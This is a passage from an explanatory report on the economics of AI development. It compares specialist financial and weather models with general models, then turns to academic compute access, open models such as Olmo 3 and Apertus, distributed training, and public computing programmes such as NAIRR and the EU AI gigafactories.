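Much of this material was available to others. Web pages made up 82% of the financial half of the data, anyone can download company filings, and Bloomberg's own writing supplied only about one token in 140. Bloomberg's advantage was mostly the years it had spent selecting, cleaning and dating the documents.

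Bloomberg budgeted 1.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. That much compute required about 1.1 trillion tokens under the scaling rules it followed, more than it had. Bloomberg chose not to add general text to make up the difference because it didn't want finance to fall below half of the total. It therefore settled on about 50 billion parameters and reserved roughly 30% of the compute for failures and restarts.

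The final run took about 53 days on 512 chips, or 650,000 GPU-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is $1.3 million. Bloomberg stopped after 569 billion tokens because the model was no longer getting better at predicting text held back from training. By the usual formula, the compute was

6 × (5.06 × 10¹⁰) × (5.69 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

or slightly less than Liquid AI later used for LFM2.5-1.2B. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in the same month as Bloomberg's paper, is about 120 times as large.

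Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open general models. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5% on five public financial tests, while BLOOM, the best of the others, averaged 54.4% despite using more than twice the training compute. The lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, in which models classify a text as good or bad news for a company or country. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5% on these tests, and the best of the other models averaged 35.8%. Financial sentiment can differ from ordinary sentiment, since investors may welcome a headline about 10,000 job cuts.

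These results show that financial text helped at a given scale, but not how BloombergGPT compared with the frontier, because none of the three rivals was close to it.

### How GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for the July 2023 version of GPT-4 on the same five public tests. The table also includes small models, each trained for one task. All scores are percentages.

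| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic (FiQA) | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of financial news (Financial PhraseBank) | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

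GPT-4's largest leads were 35 points on the sentiment of financial news and 33 points on ConvFinQA. ConvFinQA requires a model to calculate with figures from a company's tables and keep track of earlier questions, so better general reasoning probably helped more there than familiarity with financial language. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain its advantage.

GPT-4 averaged about 79% over the five public tests, 16 points more than BloombergGPT. The comparison is imperfect because BloombergGPT's scores come from Bloomberg's paper, and outsiders couldn't run the model or repeat the internal tests on which it had done best. But differences in method are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

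The small models beat both large ones at classifying headlines and finding names. They cost very little to train, but they are useful only for work that closely resembles their training examples. The small model that found 82.7% of names was trained on similar financial agreements, while the same kind of model trained on general text scored 17.2%.

### Newer financial models

Later developers mostly stopped pre-training financial models from scratch. *FinLoRA* (2025) describes FinGPT, whose developers applied low-rank adaptation to open models and reported better results than BloombergGPT's. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) calls such specialisation common and cites a case where a carefully fine-tuned model beat much larger ones on a specific task.

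Financial fine-tuning has a poor record across a wider range of work. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) tested 21 models on questions drawn from users of financial platforms in China and the United States. The table shows average scores over nine tasks when the models answered without worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Human financial experts | – | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 61.5% |
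| Qwen3-235B, general open-weight model | 235 billion | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, general open-weight model | 32 billion | 41.3% |
| Dianjin-R1, financial model | 32 billion | 35.7% |
| FinX1, financial model | 70 billion | 27.9% |
| Fin-R1, financial model | 7 billion | 11.5% |

The researchers blame the financial models' training data, which came mainly from public financial data sets and covered too few kinds of work. Age is probably another reason, since some of the financial models were built on general models older than Qwen3. Fin-R1's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 21.0% without any financial training, almost twice Fin-R1's score.

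He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, found the same decline on a different task. They planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents and asked models to find them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.9%. Of two finance models built on it, Fin-R1 scored 3.2% and the 7-billion-parameter version of Dianjin-R1 scored 15.8%. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0% when it could reason before answering and 17.4% when it couldn't. On this task, switching to the newer model with reasoning would have helped a company far more than fine-tuning the old one.

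Training on the task itself worked better. He and colleagues report that it improved Qwen3-14B's score of 43.2% by 10.7%. If they mean percentage points, the trained model beat GPT-4o, which scored 48.3%, the highest of the other models they tested. GPT-4o had also helped write and check the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

Both studies leave out the general models released later in 2026. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested newer ones on 220 investment-research tasks and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 46.4%, nearly as much as the best closed models, at less than a quarter of the cost. A bank that wants a cheaper alternative to those closed models can therefore start with a general open-weight model and may not need one specialized for finance.

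### How an AI weather forecast works

A conventional forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis. ECMWF combines about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations with its previous short-range forecast. A supercomputer then uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions will change at each point on a grid.

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) starts from the same analysis but replaces the physics calculation with a neural network trained on past weather. The network predicts conditions a few hours ahead, takes that prediction as its next input and repeats the process until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

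ECMWF put the first version of AIFS into operation on February 25, 2025, alongside its physics model. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was more accurate than the physics model on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20%. AIFS also used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. That saving excludes the analysis each forecast starts from, which ECMWF still produces with its physics system.

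In July 2025 ECMWF added AIFS ENS, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain why earlier AI models did this poorly. Their developers trained them to minimise the average squared error, which rewards a cautious, smoothed-out map over a sharp one that might be wrong. For AIFS ENS, ECMWF had the model make two forecasts at a time and scored them together. In simplified form,

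score = average error of the two forecasts − ½ × difference between them

and lower is better. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C and both forecasts are 18°C, the score is 2. If one is 18°C and the other 22°C, the average error is still 2 but the score is 0. The model therefore can't do well by producing the same safe forecast twice.

AIFS ENS has 229 million parameters. ECMWF trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather, for 1979 to 2017, and on its own analyses for 2016 to 2023. The model takes more compute than its parameter count suggests, because the network applies its parameters at many thousands of points on the globe for every forecast step. ECMWF's articles on AIFS don't give its training compute. Google's GraphCast, an earlier model of the same general kind, took about four weeks to train on 32 TPUs, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours, and BloombergGPT's final run took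 30 times as many.

### Aardvark Weather

Aardvark Weather, from a team led by the University of Cambridge, also skips the analysis and produces a forecast directly from raw observations. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025) reports that this takes about one second on four A100s. ECMWF's physics system needs about 1,000 node-hours for the analysis and forecast, where a node is one of the supercomputer's servers.

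Aardvark's inputs are public and total 0.73 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. About 95% of the data is satellite measurements, and the rest includes readings from weather stations, ships and balloons. The developers say Aardvark performed strongly against operational systems at forecasting temperature and wind at weather stations.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that its researchers could not reproduce Aardvark's published station scores with the released model. The Aardvark team had released the fully tuned version for only one forecast length. The later researchers adapted the released components to produce a range of forecasts, using about 65 A100-hours, which would cost about $130 at $2 an hour. That figure covers only fine-tuning, and training Aardvark from scratch took more compute.

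ECMWF has been developing a similar method and began producing such forecasts in real time in November 2026, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes.

### Competition from Google, Nvidia and Microsoft

Low training costs have not kept large companies out. Google has released several weather models, Nvidia has FourCastNet and Microsoft has Aurora. Jason Lee's *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (2026) collects published comparisons for Google's models and others. The table adds ECMWF's results for its own models.

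| AI model | Compared with | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's GraphCast | ECMWF's physics model | better on over 90% of 1,380 measures | Lee |
| Google's GenCast | ECMWF's physics ensemble | better on 97.2% of 1,320 measures | Lee |
| AIFS, first version | ECMWF's physics model | up to 20% better | ECMWF |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF's physics ensemble | up to 25% better, but worse for wind near the ground | Lang and Magnusson |
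| GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi | ECMWF's physics model, on record heat, cold and wind | consistently worse | Lee |

Developers chose the measures in the first four rows, and a long list of measures can hide failures in the weather that matters most. The last row comes from a study published in May 2026. A model trained on past weather has few examples of record-breaking conditions, but the laws of physics still apply to them. AIFS ENS also underestimated the rain from Storm Hans in April 2025, when up to 446 millimetres fell on parts of the Alps in a day. The physics ensemble underestimated it by less, but AIFS ENS predicted the temperatures in a French heatwave two weeks later more accurately.

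None of these rows compares Google directly with ECMWF. Lang and Magnusson report that ECMWF's training method gave more accurate forecasts in tests than diffusion, which GenCast uses to turn random noise into a forecast through repeated refinement. ECMWF was judging its own work, but Google and Nvidia have since adopted the same approach to training. A public organisation with far fewer chips than either company was still able to develop a method that both wanted to use.

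The large companies also depend on ECMWF. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) reports that the vast majority of AI weather models rely on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis for training and on ECMWF's analyses to start their forecasts. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years, and ECMWF expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

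### When a niche protects a developer

Finance and weather differ in several ways that could explain why general models replaced one specialist and not the other.

| | Financial documents | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | text and tables | physical measurements |
| Access to the data | partly private | largely public |
| Effect of better general models | large gains | no clear gain |
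| How people check success | experts judge most answers | instruments measure the outcome within days |

Private data explain the least about why specialist models succeed. Bloomberg had a partly private archive and still lost its lead, while weather models have done well on public data. Private data help only if rival models can't learn the same skill from other sources, and general models learned to read company accounts from other text.

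The form of the data matters more. A general language model gets better at working with financial documents whenever its reading and reasoning improve, so a specialist has to keep pace with the best general models. Weather forecasting requires calculating values such as tomorrow's wind at every point on a grid, and reading more text does little to teach a model to do that. General models could still threaten weather specialists by writing and training weather models themselves, since much of the data and code is public.

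Quick, objective checks let a small developer improve its model without paying experts to grade the answers, and prove to customers that the model works. But a clear result is not enough if the outcome is mostly unpredictable. In BizFinBench.v2's test of predicting share prices to within 1%, GPT-5 was right 32.1% of the time and human experts 32.3%. In a trading test, GPT-5 lost 13.8%, while a simple strategy of buying recent winners doubled the money invested. One trading period is weak evidence of skill, because luck has a large effect on returns.

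None of this guarantees a small developer an income, because developers of specialist models still compete with one another even where their niche protects them from chatbots. Google can use the same free weather data, and ECMWF makes AIFS openly available. A start-up that sells forecasts has to offer something the public agencies don't, such as predictions for one wind farm.

### Law as a further test

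Legal work resembles finance on most of these points. The data are text, general models are getting better at reading it, and checking an answer takes a lawyer's time. Court decisions are largely public, but clients' documents are private. Specialist legal models are therefore likely to lose their lead.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how two leading suppliers of legal assistants, Harvey and Thomson Reuters, built their products by fine-tuning OpenAI's models on their own legal data. Thomson Reuters' assistant, CoCounsel, used about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers had refined over six months. Like most newer financial developers, both companies avoided pre-training.

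Later events at Harvey fit the prediction. In May 2025, Harvey said that seven models outperformed its original system on its own test of legal work, and it began to offer models from Anthropic and Google as well. It kept its customers while changing the underlying models. This is one company's test of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than the financial benchmarks.

Qian and colleagues also use a theoretical model to ask who gains when computing gets cheaper. In the model, one company supplies the base model, and two competing firms pay to fine-tune it and sell the results. Cheaper computing makes fine-tuning cheaper, but both firms can then spend more on quality, and the extra competition can reduce their profits. The supplier's profits rise. They assume a single supplier, whereas Harvey could choose among several, which gives it more bargaining power.

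### Customers and data without a model

Bloomberg's later choices support the view that owning a model matters less than having customers and data. Bloomberg serves financial professionals through its Terminal. Wayne Barlow, who runs the Terminal's products, told A-Team Insight for *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that Bloomberg had built BloombergGPT for research and none of its products use it. The Terminal's AI assistant, ASKB, combines commercial models, open-weight models and small models that Bloomberg builds itself. Bloomberg made ASKB generally available to Terminal users in October 2026 (Bloomberg, *De volgende evolutie van ASKB*, 2026).

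Bloomberg can use its archive without training a large model on it. When a customer asks a question, ASKB retrieves relevant documents and figures, and a model writes an answer from them. The answer can include news from the same day, whereas BloombergGPT's financial training data ended in July 2022. Bloomberg's software can also check whether a number in the answer appears in the source. When a better model comes out, Bloomberg can switch to it and keep the rest of the system.

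The approach has weaknesses. Bloomberg doesn't publish accuracy figures for ASKB, so customers have to test it or take the company's word. Some of its content is also available elsewhere. Third Bridge supplies ASKB with more than 100,000 transcripts of interviews with industry experts, but also offers them through ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic are also pursuing the same banks and investors directly, competing with companies that own financial data or workflow software (PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026)).

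This is only partly encouraging for a small developer. Bloomberg spent four decades building its archive and customer base, and a start-up may find those harder to acquire than a $1.3 million training run. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that even a specialist model that beats general models in its niche may fail to find users, because most people prefer a single assistant. They propose software that sends each question to the most suitable model. Several of them work for Martian, which sells such software, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

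ASKB already works somewhat like this, since Bloomberg uses different models for different steps and chooses small ones where speed matters. An outside specialist could in principle supply one of those models, but Bloomberg would decide whether to use it, what to pay for it and when to replace it.

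## Ai2, Apertus and Prime Intellect: public and pooled computing

Some developers train general language models without a large company's budget. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, depends on philanthropy and grants. Swiss universities trained a model called Apertus on a public supercomputer. The start-up Prime Intellect has trained a model on chips in several countries, connected over the internet. The largest of these runs used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

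### What academic researchers can use

Universities once built most of the largest models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied 650 notable models and counted as large-scale those in the top quarter by compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced around 81%. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to money, but also to a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters, since much university research is the work of individuals or small teams. By 2024 the academic share had fallen further. Epoch AI found no notable model from a university that year, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

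For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 what computing they could use for one experiment. They typically had one to eight chips for a few days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing, and 41% said their university's cluster couldn't run a job across more than one server. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough.

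They also estimated how much a small group could do with such hardware. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 chips three days to train. With standard settings, four A100s would need 41 days to repeat the run. After the researchers tried many combinations of software improvements, such as splitting the model's stored numbers among the chips, the estimate fell to 18 days. They extrapolated from a few timed training steps, so the figure leaves out breakdowns and failed attempts.

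Eighteen days is manageable for a patient research group, but Pythia-1B was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Liquid AI trained its similarly sized LFM2-1.2B on 10 trillion, which would take the same four A100s about two years.

Later figures show little change in what researchers use. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined papers on large models accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 authors. The median paper used four chips, and usage stayed steady over the three years. Academic and industrial papers reported similar numbers of chips. However, only about one in six papers reported how many chips they used, and companies don't publish much of their largest work.

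An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers considered talent a tighter limit than compute. They may have said so because they had already chosen questions that fit their hardware. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample dealt with pre-training, and those papers used significantly more chips than the rest.

### Ai2's open models

Ai2 publishes its OLMo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Developers of most open-weight models release only the final parameters. Researchers can search OLMo's training data to check whether a test question was in it. They can also start from an intermediate version, change one element of the training, and repeat only the last part of the run.

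In November 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 pre-trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a thirty-fourth of what Llama 3 405B needed. Ai2 estimated that it took 56 days on 1,024 H100s to get from the start of pre-training to a finished reasoning model. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole effort cost $12–29 million in computing.

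In Ai2's tests, the reasoning model performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which was trained on more than six times as many tokens. Ai2 had help from larger developers, because its post-training data included worked reasoning generated by their open-weight models.

Ai2's main new source of money is a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science, announced in August 2025. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Spread evenly, this is about $30 million a year. That would fund roughly one effort on the scale of Olmo 3 annually if it all went on computing, but the project also has to pay researchers. Nvidia benefits from supporting Ai2 because the laboratory's work makes its chips more useful.

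The award gives Ai2 some security in 2026, but the amount is fixed while the leading AI firms' budgets grow. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI will spend $25–32 billion on R&D compute this year, around a thousand times Ai2's annual share of the award.

### Apertus and the Alps supercomputer

One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey worked at an American liberal arts college whose only AI hardware was a desktop computer with four gaming chips. Another, in Switzerland, expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. Those chips are in Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained Apertus on it with the centre's staff.

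They released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with its training code and the means to reconstruct its data. The larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, so its pre-training compute was

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run used up to 4,096 of Alps' chips and took about six million GPU-hours. Renting that time at $2 an hour would have cost $12 million, more than most university departments could raise for a single experiment. The Swiss team could do it because a public computing centre gave the project more than a third of a national supercomputer.

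The pre-trained 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a group of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 32B averaged 67.7% with about a fifth of Apertus's compute, and DeepSeek built the much stronger V3 with about half. Apertus is also weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open-weight models of its size.

This is partly because the Swiss team had other aims. It spent about 40% of its training data on languages other than English, and it removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected. English benchmarks don't measure the benefits of either choice. Apertus also uses all its parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses about one in 18. A public supercomputer can therefore supply enough compute for a model like V3, but a university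 team still has to develop the methods to use it efficiently.

### How low-communication training works

Ai2 and the Swiss team each trained on one tightly connected cluster. Prime Intellect, based in San Francisco, has tried to train models without one. In ordinary training, many copies of a model process different pieces of data and combine their corrections after every step. The copies must exchange billions of numbers within seconds, which normally requires special cables inside one building.

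Low-communication training lets each site work alone for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and compresses those changes.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the result to the shared starting point and begin again.

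In simplified form,

new parameters = starting parameters + η × average change across sites

where η sets how far to follow the average. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, one site moves it to 0.56 and another to 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so with η = 0.7 both sites continue from 0.528. The full method also carries over part of the previous rounds' changes, which smooths the path.

Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to pre-train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The sites exchanged model updates once every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes, which cut traffic a hundredfold. Storing each update in 8 bits instead of 32 cut it another fourfold, for a 400-fold reduction overall. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods cut traffic by up to about 500-fold.

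The saving makes an ordinary internet connection usable. At one gigabit a second, sending 10 billion 32-bit numbers takes more than five minutes, while one of INTELLECT-1's training steps took about 23 seconds. Sites that exchanged everything after each step would wait 93% of the time. With the compressed exchange every 100 steps, they would wait about 80 seconds in every 39 minutes, or 3% of the time.

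However, each site needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. Full fine-tuning takes 14 bytes per parameter, so INTELLECT-1 needs 140 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s. A conventional model with 400 billion parameters needs 5.6 terabytes, or about 70 H100s at every site, before counting intermediate calculations. Owners of single gaming chips can't take part in a run like that unless the method also divides the model among sites, which requires much more frequent communication.

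The copies also diverge while they train separately, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. Kryś and colleagues report that models trained this way did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. They don't know how much of this the method caused, since the developers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

### INTELLECT-3 is a different kind of project

Prime Intellect made its best-known model, INTELLECT-3, by post-training an existing open-weight base model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, rather than by extending this kind of pre-training. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Prime Intellect used 512 H200s in one cluster for about two months and released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. The model scored 90.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, better than Z.ai's own post-trained version.

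That result is evidence about Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning, much as Composer 2 is about Cursor's, but not about whether scattered chips can pre-train a strong model. Two months on 512 chips is about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 an hour. At the 5.5% utilisation assumed earlier for reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Z.ai had already used about five times as much to pre-train the base model.

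The table compares the runs with Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | What the compute covers | FLOP | Fraction of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | pre-training on scattered chips | 6 × 10²² | 1/1,100 |
| INTELLECT-3 | post-training only, rough estimate | 3 × 10²³ | 1/230 |
| Olmo 3 32B | pre-training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/64 |
| Apertus 70B | pre-training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/11 |

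GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer training runs are larger. Under the earlier assumptions, the model that Cursor and SpaceXAI began training in 2026 would take about 60 times as much compute as Apertus. INTELLECT-1 used about a hundredth as much compute as Apertus, so pooled training over the internet was much further from the frontier than training on a public supercomputer.

### The US National AI Research Resource

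The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free time on government, university and donated computers. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. CSET estimated that the pilot's first machines had the combined speed of about 5,000 H100s, and that AI projects would receive 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total if the chips always ran at full speed. At one-third of full speed, which is more realistic, the first allocation would have been enough to train about one Olmo 3 32B. Almost 88% of the capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer that was due to shut down in October 2024.

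Donors have since added more. NSF announced that one of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, offered a million H100-hours, which is less than Olmo 3 took. Divided equally among the 800 or so projects the pilot has supported, the donation would give each one eight H100s for less than a week.

NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. The money can't be used to buy chips or pay for research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

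New capacity has to come from elsewhere. The Texas centre's Horizon supercomputer has 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, but it also serves other sciences. In August NSF announced a further $100 million for state and regional hubs, initially ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If each hub received $10 million and spent it all on chips at $40,000 apiece, it could buy 250. That would be a great improvement for a college with four gaming chips, but far too few to pre-train a competitive general model.

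Free access doesn't automatically reach the least-resourced institutions. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and received roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A smaller institution may lack staff who can write a proposal or adapt software to an unfamiliar machine, so the new centre's training could matter as much as its chips.

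### Europe's planned gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for a much larger project of up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as the largest EU sites have now. The expected cost is €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, seven sites of the minimum size would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

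The sites won't have all those chips at the start. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes a first phase with up to twice as many processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, and a second phase with at least four times as many. The budget also looks tight. Thirty billion euros for 700,000 chips is about €43,000 ($49,000) per chip, including its building and power supply, while Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per chip for its data centre near Paris.

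Public authorities promise to buy computing time from the gigafactories once they are running, which helps the private owners borrow. The authorities will not build or own the sites. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

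The owners have to sell the rest of the capacity, and the rules let them sell it to hyperscalers. Open Future, a European think tank, objects that a programme meant to reduce dependence on American technology companies may need those companies as customers. The objection is strong, because gigafactories will need large customers with good credit for the same reason neoclouds do. However, the gigafactories' guaranteed public income makes a reserved share for researchers and small companies more secure than anything a neocloud offers.

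The EU moved the November deadline for AI gigafactory bids to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave bidders for one of the two groups of sites until February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish approving their contributions (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). In November, Nokia and four other companies announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). One of the four is Nscale, which already rents capacity to Anthropic.

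The organisers plan to choose the winners in early 2027 and expect them to start operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The first sites would therefore open around the second half of 2028, unless the later deadline delays them.

### Whether pooling narrows the gap

Supporters of pooled training argue that many chips are in clusters too small or too far apart for a large training run. If ten universities each contributed 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, together they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as Meta needed for Llama 3 405B. Prices in late 2026 strengthen the argument, because small clusters were getting cheaper while large, well-connected ones were getting more expensive. A method that lets small clusters replace a large one saves the most money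 for developers that can't afford a large one.

Kryś and colleagues reply that large companies can adopt these methods too, just as they can adopt DeepSeek's. The evidence supports them. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the basic method that INTELLECT-1 used, and OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. The largest developers also have reason to split training across sites because few places can supply enough electricity for their largest runs. Low-communication training also leaves the amount of calculation unchanged. If OpenAI applied the same method to a tenth of the chips it used at the end of 2025, it would be using 17 times as many chips as the ten universities.

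Pooling can therefore help outsiders train more capable models without bringing them closer to the leaders. This is still valuable for studying models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that universities need enough computing to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Olmo 3 is already large enough for much of this work, but researchers can't use it to study problems that appear only in the largest models.

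Organising the pool may be harder than connecting it. Each university would have to give up its 1,000 chips for three months, even though its own researchers already wait days to use four. If the run is open to strangers, the organisers also have to check that contributors did the work they reported, and Kryś and colleagues note that no system yet operates without some central coordination. Switzerland avoided both problems by putting the chips in one place and letting one institution allocate them.

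Pooling has a clearer advantage when the data can't move. Hospitals in different countries, for example, could each train on their own patients' records and share only the changes to the model. The changes can still reveal something about the records, so the hospitals would need further protection. But a large company can't match such a group just by buying more chips, because it would need the hospitals' permission to use the data.
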